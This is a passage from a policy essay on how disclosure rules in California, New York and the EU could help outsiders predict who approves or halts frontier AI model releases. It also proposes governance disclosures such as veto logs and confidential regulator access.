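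A developer could therefore write that "senior leadership" reviews the test results and probably satisfy California's law, while telling a forecaster almost nothing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that xAI's framework did not define who has authority to decide, although the law had been in force since January. New York's version requires developers to describe the same subjects "in detail", according to the State Senate's bill text. That wording might support a demand for names or job titles, but nobody has tested it yet.

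California's law has stronger rules on changes. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why. That description lets outsiders at least tell whether a gap concerns test results or governance.

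Both states apply these duties only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York originally used computing power to decide which developers counted as large, but switched to revenue in the final version. Revenue is a poor measure of the risk because a laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a dangerous model before it has many customers. xAI is less likely to be exempt from these duties now that SpaceX owns it, because affiliates' revenue counts.

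The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires the most useful information of any current rule. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a developer that signs must write a safety framework that describes whether, and by what process, outsiders, "including governments", influence its decisions to proceed with a model. Before putting a model on the European market, it must also write a report describing how it decided to proceed and whether such outsiders had any input.

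These duties would cover some of the hardest cases for forecasters. For example, if OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in Europe, its report should have mentioned the White House's request to limit the first users. "External actors" could also include an investor or a cloud company that pressed for an earlier launch. But pressure that a developer only anticipates, such as the loss of a funding payment, might not count as input.

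The code also describes how signatories can divide responsibility for severe risks. A board committee or an independent body oversees the work. Executives who run research or products manage the risks, and an executive with no responsibility for either area monitors them. A separate person or body, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the system works. From this, a reader would learn who is supposed to raise an objection, but not necessarily whose decision stands if the head of research and the head of risk disagree.

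Most of this information goes to the EU's AI Office, which must receive the reports without redactions unless national security law requires them. Developers publish only summaries, and only "as necessary" (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). A developer owes a report when it puts a model on the market, but it may never have to explain why it shelved a model before launch. The AI Office will therefore collect far more accounts of approvals than of refusals.

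Meta declined to sign, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures that it thought went beyond the AI Act (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)). It must still comply with the act but can show this in other ways. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. That chapter contains all the duties described above, so xAI accepted them too. The European Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)), so there has been little time to see how specific the answers must be.

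### Does disclosure improve forecasts?

Research on financial analysts suggests that disclosure helps most when someone checks it, as China's audit office did with state-linked companies, or when it bears directly on the outcome being predicted. Analysts who shared an owner with a company benefited most from that tie when the company's managers issued no forecasts, so published forecasts may partly replace private access.

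The evidence that lists of owners and affiliates improve forecasts is weaker. Analysts struggled to make accurate forecasts for Taiwanese companies with deep corporate chains and American companies whose insiders held extra votes, even though the companies had to disclose these arrangements. The forecasts might have been even worse without disclosure, but neither study could test that.

A little-noticed part of the EU code requires the closest thing in AI to a manager's earnings forecast. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions. If developers published these estimates, outsiders could use them to predict when a company will declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and could later check how accurate they were.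 I expect publishing the estimates would improve such predictions more than any list of shareholders would.

### Five proposals

Several further disclosures could help outsiders predict who will make a decision and what that person or body would choose.

| Proposal | Uncertainty it would reduce | Uncertainty that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Publish trust and investor agreements | Who has a legal right to intervene | Whether they would use it |
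| Publish one page on who can approve or stop a release | Who is supposed to decide | Whether practice follows the page |
| Give notice of changes in legal form | Whether an old description still applies | How much the new form affects releases |
| Log each use or waiver of a safety veto | How often each body intervenes | Informal pressure, and how it would treat an unusual model |
| Give regulators confidential access | Most of the above, for regulators | Nearly all of it, for everyone else |

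A change in legal form would take developers the least work to disclose. OpenAI, for example, already has to notify California's attorney general of a change of control, so making that notice public would add little work. California could extend its 30-day rule for safety frameworks to a developer's charter and to any agreement about control of its board. Outsiders would then have learned by June 2024, instead of in August 2025, that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation, but this would hardly have improved their forecasts of its releases.

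Publishing governance agreements would help more at OpenAI than at Anthropic, which has already filed its trust agreement. OpenAI could release the contract that grants the Safety and Security Committee's powers and the board resolution that defines them. Outsiders could then check which releases the committee can halt and how quickly it must act. Neither document should need to contain model designs or prices, so commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them.

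Supplier and investor contracts are harder to disclose because a competitor could use the prices and capacity figures in them. A developer could publish only the clauses that affect when it releases a model. For example, it could disclose that it must launch on a partner's cloud at the same time as on its own service. It could also say whether it would lose any promised funding if it delayed a release by three months, without revealing its revenue target. This would still give rivals a hint about its finances, and a supplier might have to consent.

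### One page on who decides

Outsiders could predict better if a developer listed everyone who must approve a release and everyone who can stop one, and said whether each can act alone. The developer could also disclose how much time is allowed for an objection, what happens if a seat is vacant or a vote is tied, and when it last changed the disclosure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy for a hypothetical developer, includes a part on defining responsibilities that a company could adapt.

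OpenAI's page would describe in one place the powers that are now spread across several documents. The most useful line on Anthropic's page might be that the trust has no general veto over releases.

But a formal statement can mislead people if the company does not follow it. Suppose the company states on the page that the board makes the final decision. As in the earlier example, the board would halt a release with probability 0.8 and management with probability 0.1. If an outsider believes the statement, their forecast of a halt rises from 0.45 to 0.8, even though the probability is 0.1 if management actually decides.

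| Who decides in practice | Expected Brier score of the outsider who believes the page | Expected Brier score of the outsider who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| The board | 0.16 | 0.2825 |
| Management | 0.58 | 0.2125 |

Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who believes the page gains 0.1225 when it is right and loses 0.3675 when it is wrong. Because the loss is three times the gain, the page improves the forecast on average only if it is right more than three-quarters of the time. In November 2023, a page that accurately described the OpenAI board's legal powers would still have been wrong about who prevailed.

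Legal penalties could make the page more reliable. California and New York forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A developer that put the page in its framework would therefore take some legal risk by ignoring it. The prohibition does not cover statements made reasonably and in good faith, and it would not help in a crisis like OpenAI's.

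### A record of vetoes and waivers

A log of decisions would let outsiders compare the page with what happened. Each entry could give the date, the body that acted, the type of decision and the length of any delay. The log should include waivers, where a body with the power to insist on a safeguard lets a release go ahead without it. For OpenAI's Astra, an entry could have shown whether management or the committee caused the delay, and who agreed to proceed before the company had updated its framework.

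The log would grow slowly. If OpenAI's committee made its two formal requests for delay while reviewing 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for that 10% rate would run from about 1% to 32%. A forecaster could then rule out that the committee objects to most releases, but could not tell whether to expect an objection once in 50 models or once in four.

Logging could also change behaviour. Directors who know that the public will read about a formal veto might instead phone to ask for an extra month of tests, and that request would not appear in the log. A rule could require developers to log any delay that a board or trustee requested, however informally, but it would be hard to enforce because only a few insiders would know about the call.

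Publishing an entry immediately could also be dangerous. If a company announced that its committee had stopped a model because of its skill at cyberattacks, thieves would learn that the model was worth stealing, and competitors would learn what it could do. If the developer were listed, the news could also move its share price. Publishing entries after six months, without technical details, would avoid most of these problems. Outsiders would get the log too late to make predictions about that model, but they could still learn from it how the committee behaves.

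Some people might come under pressure if a statement or log identified them, because investors, customers, and any government that objected to a safeguard would know whom to lobby. Developers can reduce this risk by naming an office or committee instead of a person, and by recording a committee's decision without individual votes. These steps offer little protection when one well-known person runs the committee. But Zico Kolter, whose position at OpenAI is already public, testified that nobody had pushed back against his committee's requests. This is weak evidence that publicity need not make the job impossible.

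### Confidential access for regulators

Regulators can receive documents that are too sensitive to publish. New York's law requires large developers to send its AI office summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, but the office may share them with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

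If regulators shared the material, developers wouldn't have to send it many times, and a state without its own experts could use New York's analysis. But the summaries cover risk, so regulators would still have to ask who controls a release. A shared system would also be a more valuable target for thieves and would give more officials access to secrets.

Staffing may limit the benefit of disclosure more than secrecy does. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, even though they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under the code's strictest rules. Reading a trust agreement also requires corporate lawyers, and a unit built to test models may not have them.

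A regulator's confidential access helps outside forecasters only if the regulator publishes something. From January 2028, New York's office must produce a yearly report, which may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could report the number of releases that boards, trusts and safety committees had delayed, without naming the companies. This would give forecasters a base rate for such delays, which they now lack. Because there are so few large developers, readers might guess which company was responsible for an unusual case, so the office might have to combine several years of data.

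Regulators also have interests of their own. A government that buys a developer's models could use a confidential account of the developer's internal disagreements to press for looser limits on its use of the models. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic might reasonably prefer to give such an account to an independent evaluator.

### When complexity protects a mission

Developers can reply that some of the complexity in their governance has a purpose. Anthropic would be easier to understand if each share carried one vote and shareholders elected the whole board, but investors could then more easily replace directors who delayed a profitable model. The easiest structure to understand may be a single founder with all the votes, and few people would recommend it for that reason alone. A rule that rewarded simplicity could therefore improve forecasts while removing a safeguard.

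I find this reply persuasive for provisions whose purpose a company can explain. Anthropic could say in two sentences that its founders' fixed majority stops outside investors from forcing a change of management, and that the trust's directors are meant to check the founders. Readers could then judge whether the arrangement works. But the reply doesn't justify complexity that protects nothing, such as the two OpenAI documents that describe the same committee's powers differently.

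Publishing the agreement that sets out the trustees' powers would show outsiders the limits on a developer's managers, who can usually read it already. A developer might argue that managers behave more cautiously when they are unsure what the trustees would do, and that publishing the exact procedure would show them how to get around it. This is a poor reason for secrecy if the managers already know the procedure.
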